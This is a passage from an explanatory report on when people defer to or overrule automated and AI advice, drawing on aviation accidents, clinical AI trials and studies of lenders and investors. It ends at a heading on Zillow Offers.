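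In June 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and failed to recover despite repeated stall warnings, and it crashed. In this case the pilots should have paid more attention to the automation, though the crucial warning was hard to pick out among the many others.

The crash also raised concerns that automation had left pilots with too little practice at flying in difficult conditions. This suggests a slower way for investment to increase deference. If an organisation relies on a system for years, its staff may lose the skill to do better than the system when it fails. They would then be right to overrule it less often, even though it had not improved.

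### When overruling is more dangerous

Regulators want pilots to give up almost all discretion with one cockpit system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It detects nearby aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend. When two aircraft are on a collision course, their systems coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a cargo Boeing 757 and a passenger Tupolev 154 approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger less than a minute before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the aircraft's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. One member of the Tupolev's crew pointed out the command to climb, but another replied that the controller was guiding them down.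 The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS while the Tupolev's followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the Boeing received its first command, killing all 71 people on board.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, names the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev's descent as the immediate causes. It also found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Tupolev's crew had not simply broken a clear rule. The crew followed the controller's advice over that of TCAS, rather than trusting their own judgement over a machine's.

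The controller had less information than TCAS. He did not know which commands the two systems had given the crews, and the Boeing's pilots reported their descent to him only 13 seconds before the collision. The BFU concluded that crews must obey a TCAS command without delay and tell the controller afterwards, because there may be no time to discuss it and the system works only if everyone complies. Pilots must now follow these commands immediately even if they contradict air traffic control, according to *Resolution advisories* (2025) from FOCA, the Swiss civil aviation office, and guidance from the airline association IATA and the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL.

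The rule tells pilots to act before they have checked other information, which in most settings would invite automation bias. It makes sense here because if one crew disobeys its command, it can become dangerous for the other to obey. Suppose each crew independently has a probability q of moving in the opposite direction to its command. The two aircraft then move in the same direction with probability 2q(1 − q), which is about 10 per cent when q is 5 per cent and about 45 per cent when q is 34 per cent. A doctor who wrongly rejects an AI's diagnosis does not usually turn a colleague's correct decision into a mistake.

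In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data from nine million hours of real flights to see how pilots responded to TCAS commands. They classified 38 per cent of commands as followed. In 58 per cent of cases, the crew either did not follow the command or flew in the opposite direction. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, puts the share flown in the opposite direction at 34 per cent. These events rarely end in disaster, partly because not every alert involves commands to both aircraft and there is usually some room to spare.

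Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the command, which suggests that some crews were slow rather than unwilling, but crews still failed to fly almost a third of the commands correctly. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* did not examine the reasons, so we don't know how many pilots deliberately overruled the system and how many were surprised or confused. Few hospitals or banks are likely to be as committed to an AI adviser as aviation authorities are to TCAS, yet pilots don't reliably obey TCAS even though they are required to.

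## When do clinicians follow wrong AI advice, and when do they ignore it?

Like pilots, clinicians sometimes follow wrong advice from a machine and sometimes ignore correct advice. In one experiment, researchers planted deliberately wrong suggestions for some scans, and radiologists misjudged most of those scans. In a trial at Kenyan clinics, staff fully followed fewer than a fifth of an AI adviser's most serious warnings, although experts judged nearly all of the advice sound. If investment affects how much clinicians defer to AI, it does so in addition to whatever causes both of these behaviors.

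### Planted errors on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known medical experiment on automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. With each mammogram they saw a category that they believed an AI had suggested, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the supposed AI credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

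| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall, if 12 suggestions in 40 are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

Dratsch said in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that it was surprising that the AI's suggestions affected even the most experienced group, who had been working for more than 15 years on average. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated how worrying a scan was.

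The table does not show how much harm the wrong advice did because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI. If the inexperienced group would have been right 60 per cent of the time without it, correct suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones took away about 40. In that case, even an AI that was wrong three times in ten would have left the group slightly better off. If the group would have been right 75 per cent of the time without AI, harm from wrong suggestions explains nearly all of the gap in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions.

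In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the advice was wrong far more often than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. If the advice were wrong in only 2 per cent of cases and the radiologists responded as they did here, wrong suggestions would lower the inexperienced group's overall accuracy by about one percentage point. But the group might do worse on those cases than it did here, because people check less when errors are rare.

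The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product. They all received the same description, so the experiment couldn't test whether a less impressive product would have earned less trust. Being new might also have made the system seem unproven. The ten correct suggestions probably did more than the description to build trust. If good systems are right 90 per cent of the time and poor ones 60 per cent, ten right answers in a row raise the chance that a system is good from 50 to 98 per cent. It was therefore reasonable for the radiologists to trust the adviser until it started making mistakes.

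In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice, believing it came from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. This suggests that doctors defer to credible advice in general and that calling it AI adds little. The result doesn't show whether an expensive AI would influence them more than a cheap one.

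### Errors the doctors would have made anyway

A doctor who agrees with an AI's wrong diagnosis hasn't necessarily deferred to it, because a misleading case can lead both to the same mistake. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment that could check whether doctors had deferred. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4o listened to every consultation and proposed diagnoses, but the doctors saw them in only about half of the consultations, chosen at random.

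When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 56 per cent of consultations where the doctor could see it and 39 per cent where the doctor couldn't. So about 70 per cent of what looks like deference would probably have happened without any advice. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), but the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Overall, seeing the AI's suggestions helped. The doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one in 75 per cent of consultations with visible advice and 62 per cent without. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the system.

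*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a larger trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without an AI adviser. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3 per cent), and the pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of the 120. In 81 of those 93 they had also been wrong without the AI, so only 12 went from a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

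Those 12 readings are a tiny share of the total mainly because wrong advice was rare and tended to concern cases that the pathologists also got wrong on their own. The small share doesn't show that they were good at resisting errors. They were wrong on their own in at least 81 of the 120 cases, so they had at most 39 right answers to lose, and they lost 12 of them, or at least 31 per cent. Some of these changes may be chance, because a pathologist who reads the same slide twice can reach two different conclusions.

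Experience seems to help clinicians resist wrong AI advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for bulging arteries, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readers, the last result can't show that experts are unaffected, and the mammography experiment suggests that they aren't. But a hospital that buys AI to make up for a shortage of senior staff may be giving it to the people least able to overrule it.

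Clinicians can also make omission errors, in which they miss something because the AI failed to flag it. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases while a device tracked their eyes. For cancers that the AI had missed, the median share that readers detected fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they also spent less time looking at these cancers. The same readers examined the cases with and without AI, a comparison that the mammography experiment lacks. But the study contained far more AI errors than routine screening would.

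The Swedish MASAI trial suggests that such errors don't outweigh the benefits in routine practice. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. If radiologists had been missing many more cancers because the AI hadn't flagged them, more cancers should have caused symptoms before the next screening. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the trial tested AI-supported screening as a whole and did not measure how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes.

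### Advice from language models

Doctors may find a language model's diagnosis harder to dismiss than a mark on a scan, because it comes in fluent prose, often with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

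About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those whose advice contained errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since only half of the cases had altered advice, the drop on those cases was probably about 28 points.

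The physicians could have avoided the errors by not looking at the advice, so making an AI adviser optional doesn't prevent over-reliance. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had received it. It also had no group that worked without AI. Its advice had serious errors in half the cases, which is even less realistic than the advice in the mammography experiment.

More recent experiments have used the mistakes that language models make on their own. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered each question, saw an answer and sources from an AI adviser called CORA, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

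Chanda and colleagues scored reliance as Schemmer's team proposed, counting only disagreements in which either the physician or the AI was right.

| Disagreement | Cases | Physician ended with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right | 171 | 110 (64%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong | 48 | 31 (65%) |

Although the two percentages are nearly the same, under-reliance caused more errors than over-reliance because the AI was right much more often in these disagreements. Physicians failed to adopt correct advice 61 times and gave up a correct answer for wrong advice only 17 times. They ended with 141 right answers in the 219 cases. If they had never overruled the AI, they would have had 171.

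The physicians might have beaten both strategies if they had been better at recognising the AI's mistakes. They kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the sources at random, so a physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Still, the result suggests that apparent evidence for a particular answer can strongly influence people, whatever they think of the system in general.

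The form of the advice also affects whether clinicians follow it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, showed GPT-4's diagnoses to American radiologists in several formats. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists agreed with it between 25 and 80 per cent of the time, depending on the format and on whether the explanation was also wrong. All the diagnoses came from the same system, so neither its price nor its maker can explain this range.

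Clinicians in other studies used AI advice more selectively or seemed to neglect it. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians reviewed AI recommendations. They often adopted only some of them and made very few harmful changes. In an American trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with it and 74 per cent without, although GPT-4 scored 92 per cent on its own. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked poor questions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

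Where the model behind this advice was identified, it was GPT-4, GPT-4o or Llama 4, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but doctors may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

### Warnings that clinicians ignore

The best evidence of clinicians ignoring AI in real care comes from Kenya. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 clinics with 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. Half of them had a language model in their electronic records that checked their notes as they wrote and issued a red alert when it classified something as incorrect or harmful.

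A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They rated 91.8 per cent as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and only 4.2 per cent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet the clinical officers fully followed 19.5 per cent of the advice, partly followed 57.3 per cent and ignored 23.2 per cent. The panel thought the officers' decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6 per cent of cases.

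It is less clear that patients suffered. Advice can be safe and appropriate without making much difference, and most patients in primary care recover anyway. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinical officer had the AI and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase.

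The conditions seemed unlikely to produce deference. The language model cost about four US cents per patient, and the clinical officers were free to disregard it, with no incentives or enforcement. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, a study of an AI tool at the same group of clinics, found that staff had used it in 47 per cent of visits eight months after its introduction. Some bypassed it because they felt confident about the patient's problem. These results are consistent with low investment leading to low deference, but they don't test this, because no clinic had a costlier system or a stronger mandate for comparison.

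False alarms are a more familiar reason for ignoring a warning. After enough of them, people may start to ignore true alarms too, which is called alert fatigue. Sánchez reports an external check of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted before anyone evaluated it independently. In 38,455 hospital stays, it flagged 33 per cent of the patients who had sepsis and 17 per cent of those who didn't, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. These figures imply that about 66 patients per 1,000 had sepsis.

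| Per 1,000 hospital stays | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has sepsis | 22 | 44 |
| Patient does not have sepsis | 159 | 775 |

A nurse who dismissed every alert would be right 88 per cent of the time, so a very high override rate, like a very low one, is little evidence of how well staff judge alerts. Responding to an alert is worthwhile if missing a case of sepsis does more than about seven times as much harm as responding to a false alarm (159 false alarms ÷ 22 correct alerts). A quick look at the patient is easily worthwhile by this measure, but giving every flagged patient a large amount of intravenous fluid might not be. With a system this inaccurate, the best policy may be to check every alert and follow few of them.

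Good advice can also fail to change behaviour when following it uses scarce resources. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency call centre, where an AI listened to calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. The AI recognised more arrests than the dispatchers, and faster, but its alerts did not significantly increase the number that dispatchers recognised. Nobody has studied the reasons. Hildt suggests that the dispatchers may have distrusted a system that gave no explanation, or worried that its frequent false alarms would send ambulances away from other patients.

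Clinicians also sometimes follow automated advice that is wrong. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases. In another study it cites, mistaken alerts during electronic prescribing led to more prescribing errors overall.

### Why the same clinician might do both

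The accuracy of the advice explains only part of the difference. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, while hospital staff who work with a poor sepsis model see mostly false alarms. But the Kenyan clinical officers often ignored advice that was nearly always sound.

A wish to save effort could also lead clinicians to accept suggestions and ignore alerts. The radiologists had to enter a category, and accepting the one already on the screen took less thought than working out a different one. An alert about a diagnosis or a prescription interrupts work that the clinician may regard as finished, and following it can mean asking more questions, rewriting the notes or ordering a test. Clinical officers in the Kenyan trial had a median of 11 minutes for a whole consultation.

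The earlier model, in which C is the cost of a wrong decision and K the cost attached to every overruling, can include this if we add H, the effort of following the advice. Leaving blame aside, following advice that has a probability p of being wrong costs Cp + H, and overruling it costs C(1 − p) + K. It is better to overrule when

p > ½ + (K − H) ÷ 2C

Suppose C is 10. If a suggested category takes 2 units of effort to replace and none to accept, the threshold is 60 per cent. If an alert takes no effort to dismiss and 4 units to follow, the threshold is 30 per cent. Someone who thinks each has a 45 per cent chance of being wrong would accept the suggestion and dismiss the alert, while trusting both equally.

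In the model, someone could also reasonably ignore advice that is usually right. If a patient is likely to recover whatever happens, C is small. With C at 1 and H at 0.9, the threshold falls to 0.05, so a clinician would dismiss an alert with only a 6 per cent chance of being wrong. Some of the minor illnesses in the Kenyan clinics might fit this case, although the expert panel evidently thought more was at stake.

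When a system gives no alert, a clinician who does nothing is following its advice. A nurse who has learned to dismiss alerts may still feel reassured when there isn't one. With the Epic Sepsis Model that would be a mistake, because the absence of an alert lowers a patient's chance of having sepsis only from 6.6 to 5.4 per cent. Hospital staff could therefore rely too little on the system's alerts and too much on their absence, but the override rate would count only the dismissed alerts.

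Finally, the person who receives the advice may not be the one who has to act on it. A radiologist who raises a BI-RADS category leaves most of the follow-up to other people, whereas Hildt's dispatchers had to commit an ambulance and talk the caller through resuscitation if they accepted a cardiac arrest alert. The direction of the advice also matters, because accepting an alarm gave the dispatchers more work, while a doctor who rejects one may face extra legal blame if it was right.

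An employer committed to a system can influence decisions by changing the effort needed to follow or dismiss its advice, without changing anyone's opinion of the system. A hospital that wants more use from an expensive sepsis model could have each alert prepare the order for blood tests, which lowers H, or require a written reason for dismissing it, which raises K. Beebe, the UC Davis nurse, felt obliged to act on an alert she doubted, while the clinical officers in Kenya had no such obligation and often disregarded sound advice. These cases also differ in country, task, technology and other ways, so the contrast is only suggestive. A proper test would give similar clinicians the same advice as either a ready-made entry or an interrupting alert, and separately vary what they believed the system had cost.

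Spending on these systems could even make clinicians defer to them less. If a hospital buys an elaborate record system and switches on every warning it offers, staff may get so many false or trivial alerts that they start dismissing them all.

### Losing the skill to disagree

The Air France crash suggested that automation can leave pilots out of practice. AI could do the same to doctors, but this has proved hard to measure. Sánchez's review found only one study with direct evidence, by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025.

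Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection marks possible adenomas on the video as the doctor works. Four Polish centres introduced it into routine practice, but their doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

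Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648). The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The comparison was not randomised, however, so the patients could have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. The detection rate could also have been falling for an unrelated reason. A stronger design would have tracked similar centres without AI over the same six months. Even if the AI was responsible, three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less vigilant because they were used to waiting for a prompt, and better habits might quickly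 reverse that. As Sánchez points out, the study doesn't show whether the decline lasts or happens in other specialties.

The study also didn't measure overruling, because the AI was off during all the procedures it compared. But a doctor who misses more adenomas when working without AI is presumably less likely to spot one that the AI has failed to mark. The doctor would then make more omission errors even without trusting the AI any more than before.

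It doesn't follow that the hospitals would have been better off without the AI. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, computer-aided detection raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent and from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent. If a hospital gains 9 points when the AI is on and loses 6 when it is off, it comes out ahead as long as it uses the AI in more than 40 per cent of procedures. (This borrows figures from different countries and assumes that the loss of skill doesn't reduce the gain.)

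The hospital would still find it harder to give up the system, because without it doctors would detect fewer adenomas than they did before the hospital bought the AI, at least until they recovered their skills. Like the budgeted savings discussed earlier, this loss is not a sunk cost. It could also happen with free software, so the price matters here only if a hospital that has paid more makes its staff use the system more.

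## How do lenders and investors treat algorithmic advice?

Unlike clinicians, lenders often get a clear result, because a borrower either repays or doesn't. A bank can therefore check whether its staff were right to overrule a model, but normally only for the loans it makes. The bank will see if a borrower defaults after a loan officer overruled the model to approve them, but nobody finds out whether an applicant rejected against the model's advice would have repaid.

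People in finance can also overrule advice partially. A loan officer can reverse the model's approval or rejection, lend less than it recommends, or charge a lower interest rate. An investor can adopt part of a recommended portfolio. An override rate misses most of these partial changes, so researchers often measure how far people moved from the recommendation and whether the move improved the outcome.

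### Letting lenders adjust the model's credit limit

Suppliers that let business customers pay later are in effect lending to them. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran an experiment with Credit2B, a company whose AI model predicts whether such customers will pay on time. Its platform shows a risk score and a recommended credit limit for each customer.

On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of 428 lenders got a slider they could drag up or down from the recommended limit. The instructions were to use it to add their "expertise and private information". The other lenders still saw only the recommended limit.

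Lenders without the slider could depart from the model's recommendation only as far as their employers allowed. Some had to follow it strictly, while others could make small changes or needed a senior manager's approval. Most also used the platform's credit report as paperwork for approving a loan. The slider changed the limit on that report, so a lender could disagree with the model and still have the right document. In the earlier model of disagreement costs, this would reduce K, the cost attached to every overruling.

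Lenders with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18 per cent more than the others did. The platform didn't save the slider's positions, so nobody knows how often people moved it. The researchers inferred its use from the amounts lent. Total lending didn't change detectably. The lenders made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases.

Over the next two months, lenders with the slider had a 13 per cent larger reduction in late payments and sent fewer debts to collection agencies. The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model presumably had little information. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones that used social media.

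Suppliers can have information about an obscure customer that a model doesn't have. For example, one customer with weak finances assured its supplier that "we will eventually pay you guys". Lenders were also more likely to have recorded comments about the customers whose credit limits they changed most.

The slider made late payments worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. Lenders may have deliberately accepted some late payments to win big customers, since those with the slider also saw a much larger increase in orders. That trade-off would be scored as a mistake by a model that predicts only late payment.

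The experiment is good evidence that workplace obstacles can stop people from overruling a model when they would be right to do so. But the slider came with an email, a webinar and a banner encouraging lenders to use it, so the encouragement may have mattered as much as the easier paperwork. Costello and colleagues also chose which groups of customers to compare without registering a plan in advance, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

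### Do loan officers' overrides improve decisions?

Giving people more say doesn't always improve lending decisions. In a randomised experiment on car loans, *Rise of the Machines* found that an algorithm made 10.2 per cent more profit than human underwriters, with 6.8 per cent lower default rates. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. The experiment compared underwriters with the algorithm, though, and an underwriter who sees the algorithm's recommendation might do better than either alone.

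*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) found in a field experiment on loan applications that evaluators working with an algorithm did better than either the algorithm or the evaluators alone, in all four versions of the task. Tian Lu, a co-author, explained in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gain came from a fairly small set of cases in which the algorithm was wrong. Evaluators were most likely to improve a decision when they overruled the algorithm because its reasons seemed to contradict each other, but too much disagreement made decisions worse.

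From 2021 to mid-2023, a company in Zhejiang, China, let an AI system decide all its small-business loans without human intervention. It then hired experienced loan officers and gave them the final say, because a new cap on interest rates had made it harder to charge risky borrowers more and because it wanted to reach businesses whose prospects are hard to judge from data alone.

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the AI's recommendations with 24 officers' decisions on 18,490 loans approved in 2024.

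| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Length of credit | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Estimated profit | 12,109 yuan | 13,153 yuan |

These officers clearly didn't just accept the AI's terms. They offered 27 per cent more credit for 9 per cent more profit, but Chen and colleagues found that loan size explained most of the difference in profit. The comparison also assumes that the same borrowers would have defaulted on the AI's terms. So the higher profit doesn't show that officers predicted defaults better than the AI, and actual losses were too rare for the researchers to test this.

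The officer's changes reduced the estimated profit on about 43 per cent of the loans. Officers added more value when their notes contained information that is hard to put into a model, such as whether a borrower's family would help or why the business was in a lawsuit. They added less when the borrower came from their home town, or when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. Pressure to approve more loans seems to have led officers to overrule the AI for bad reasons, whereas the targets alleged in the UnitedHealth lawsuit would have kept staff close to a system's predictions.

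In July 2024 the company began explicitly evaluating officers on the quality of their loans, including how many borrowers defaulted. After that, personal ties and pressure to approve loans did less damage, but apparent fatigue and distrust of the AI did more. This may be because officers who felt more responsible for the results also changed more of the AI's terms. One officer told the researchers that "we have better judgement than the model".

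The company's institutional commitment to its AI did not stop it from giving people back the power to overrule the system. It had built the AI itself, patented parts of the technology and run its whole lending business on it for more than two years. One company's experience can't show how common such reversals are.

Older research is mixed on whether loan officers' discretion helps to predict default. Costello and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Degryse and co-authors in which discretion predicted defaults better than public information alone. In a 2011 study by Puri, Rocholl and Steffen, loans approved through discretion performed no differently from others. Equal performance could still reflect well on the officers if a model would have rejected those borrowers as too risky.

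*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which summarises 39 papers in the journal Management Science, describes experiments on demand forecasting by Balakrishnan and colleagues. People tended to give the algorithm the same weight whether or not they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. This might explain why overrides help in some cases and hurt in others.

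Suppose a model's estimates have an average squared error of 1. A lender's estimates also have an average squared error of 1 for a customer she knows well, but 9 for one she hardly knows. If her errors are independent of the model's and she always gives the model a weight of 0.7, the results are as follows.

| Customer | Error if she follows the model | Error with a weight of 0.7 | Lowest possible error |
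|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.50 (weight 0.5) |
| Hardly known | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.90 (weight 0.9) |

The same habit reduces her error by 42 per cent for one customer, where she trusts the model too much, and increases it by 30 per cent for the other, where she trusts it too little. The lenders with the slider seem to have done better, since they made their largest changes for the obscure companies where their own knowledge was probably most useful.

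### Investors who go about halfway

Investors choosing for themselves have no manager to satisfy, so their decisions give some idea of how people treat an AI adviser when nobody is pressing them to accept its advice. For *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues asked 400 employed South Koreans in spring 2024 to divide an imaginary pension balance among eleven products. All the participants bore the investment risk of their own workplace pensions. They received a bonus of up to 30,000 won, a little over $20, depending on how their choices performed in a simulation.

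After first choosing a portfolio, each participant saw one of two recommended portfolios and could revise their own. Two OpenAI models had created the recommendations from the same product information. The aggressive portfolio put 60 per cent in high-risk products, and the conservative one put 20 per cent. Participants knew only that the advice came from an AI system.

Measuring the weight of advice is harder for a portfolio than for a single number, because people can follow the advice and make unrelated changes at the same time. Choi and colleagues counted only the part of each revision that pointed towards the recommended portfolio. Suppose someone starts with 50, 30 and 20 per cent in three funds, the AI recommends 20, 30 and 50, and the person ends with 35, 20 and 45. The recommended change is (−30, 0, +30) and the actual change is (−15, −10, +25). To find the weight, we multiply the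 matching numbers, add the products to get 1,200, and divide by the sum of the squares of the recommended changes, 1,800. The person has gone two-thirds of the way to the AI's portfolio and made a separate change of (+5, −10, +5) on their own.

In the experiment, 81 per cent of participants revised their portfolio, and 95 per cent of those moved towards the advice. The average weight they gave the advice was 0.51 among those who revised and 0.41 among all participants. This is somewhat more than people typically give to another person's advice, and much less than the 0.8 that the students in Hanaki and colleagues' study gave to an algorithm's share-price forecasts. But the tasks were very different, and the students had chosen to buy the advice.

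Participants were randomly assigned one of the two recommendations, which also allowed a stricter test. If everyone had adopted the advice, the two groups' allocations to high-risk investments would have differed by 40 percentage points, but they differed by about 14. Across the whole portfolio, 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final choices. Explaining the advice had no detectable effect.

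These results are evidence against the idea that people simply do what an AI tells them. But we can't say whether moving halfway towards the advice was wise, since no portfolio was right for everyone. The two groups' final portfolios didn't differ detectably in how much extra return they offered for their risk. Some people overrated their own choices. Only 3 per cent had started with a portfolio that beat the AI's on both expected return and risk, but 27 per cent believed they had. People who wrongly believed this moved less towards the advice, but the researchers asked about the belief afterwards, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

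Advice can have large effects even when hardly anyone follows it completely. People who saw the aggressive advice ended up with noticeably more risk and an expected return 1.2 percentage points higher per year than people who saw the conservative advice. An employer that chose one of these models to advise its staff would influence how much risk they took with their pensions.

Studies of real customers also suggest that people use financial advice selectively or overlook it. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* describes a study by Bianchi and Brière of a large asset manager's automated adviser, which recommended trades that investors could reject. Those who used it earned higher returns, and letting them make the final decision cost very little compared with full automation. In another study, many users of a budgeting app ignored warnings that they were about to overdraw. They had no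 obvious reason to distrust the warnings, and the researchers attributed this to limited attention.

### Performance pay and human endorsement

Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024) found in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* that people relied more on an algorithm's advice when their own pay depended on the result, though they might be expected to check it more critically. Almost 1,500 people estimated the nightly prices of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna, about two-thirds of them with an algorithm's advice. Some received fixed pay, some earned more for accurate estimates, and some competed for a prize.

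Both kinds of incentive made people spend longer on the task and follow the algorithm more closely. Over the last five apartments, paying for accuracy added about 0.09 to the weight of advice, and competition added about 0.07. This was sensible because the algorithm's estimates were much better than the participants' own, and the formula that best predicted the real prices gave nearly all the weight to the algorithm. But the extra reliance didn't significantly reduce the errors in people's final estimates, partly because the errors also depended on how good their first guesses were.

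This complicates the comparison between a nurse or loan officer and the executive who bought the system. Staff who have more to lose from a bad decision may defer to an accurate AI adviser because they want to be right, even if they don't care about their employer's investment. The experiment changed how much participants could gain from being accurate but kept the algorithm and its cost the same.

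Greiner and colleagues also told some participants that the algorithm incorporated the views of five experts. This made them rely on it more, especially if they were on fixed pay. How the experts and the algorithm had worked together seemed to matter little. In a follow-up survey, 1,516 people rated the advice about equally credible whichever account of the collaboration they read.

Human involvement had a similar effect on customers of a large European savings bank. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), some customers received investment advice from an AI alone and others from an AI working with a human banker. The banker's involvement didn't make the advice worse, and customers followed it more, especially when the investments were risky. This seems to be because the advice felt more trustworthy, not because they thought the banker had improved it.

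A person meant to catch an AI's mistakes can also make customers less likely to reject its advice. This did no harm at the bank while the advice was good. But if a banker approved a bad recommendation without checking it properly, customers might be less likely to notice the problem than if the AI alone had given the advice.

None of these studies of lenders and investors varied how much a company had invested in its model. Hanaki and colleagues varied the price of an algorithm's forecasts, but their participants were students who paid tiny sums of their own money. The finance studies therefore show how pay, workplace rules and private knowledge affect overruling, but they don't test the effect of an employer's spending.

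### Zillow Offers

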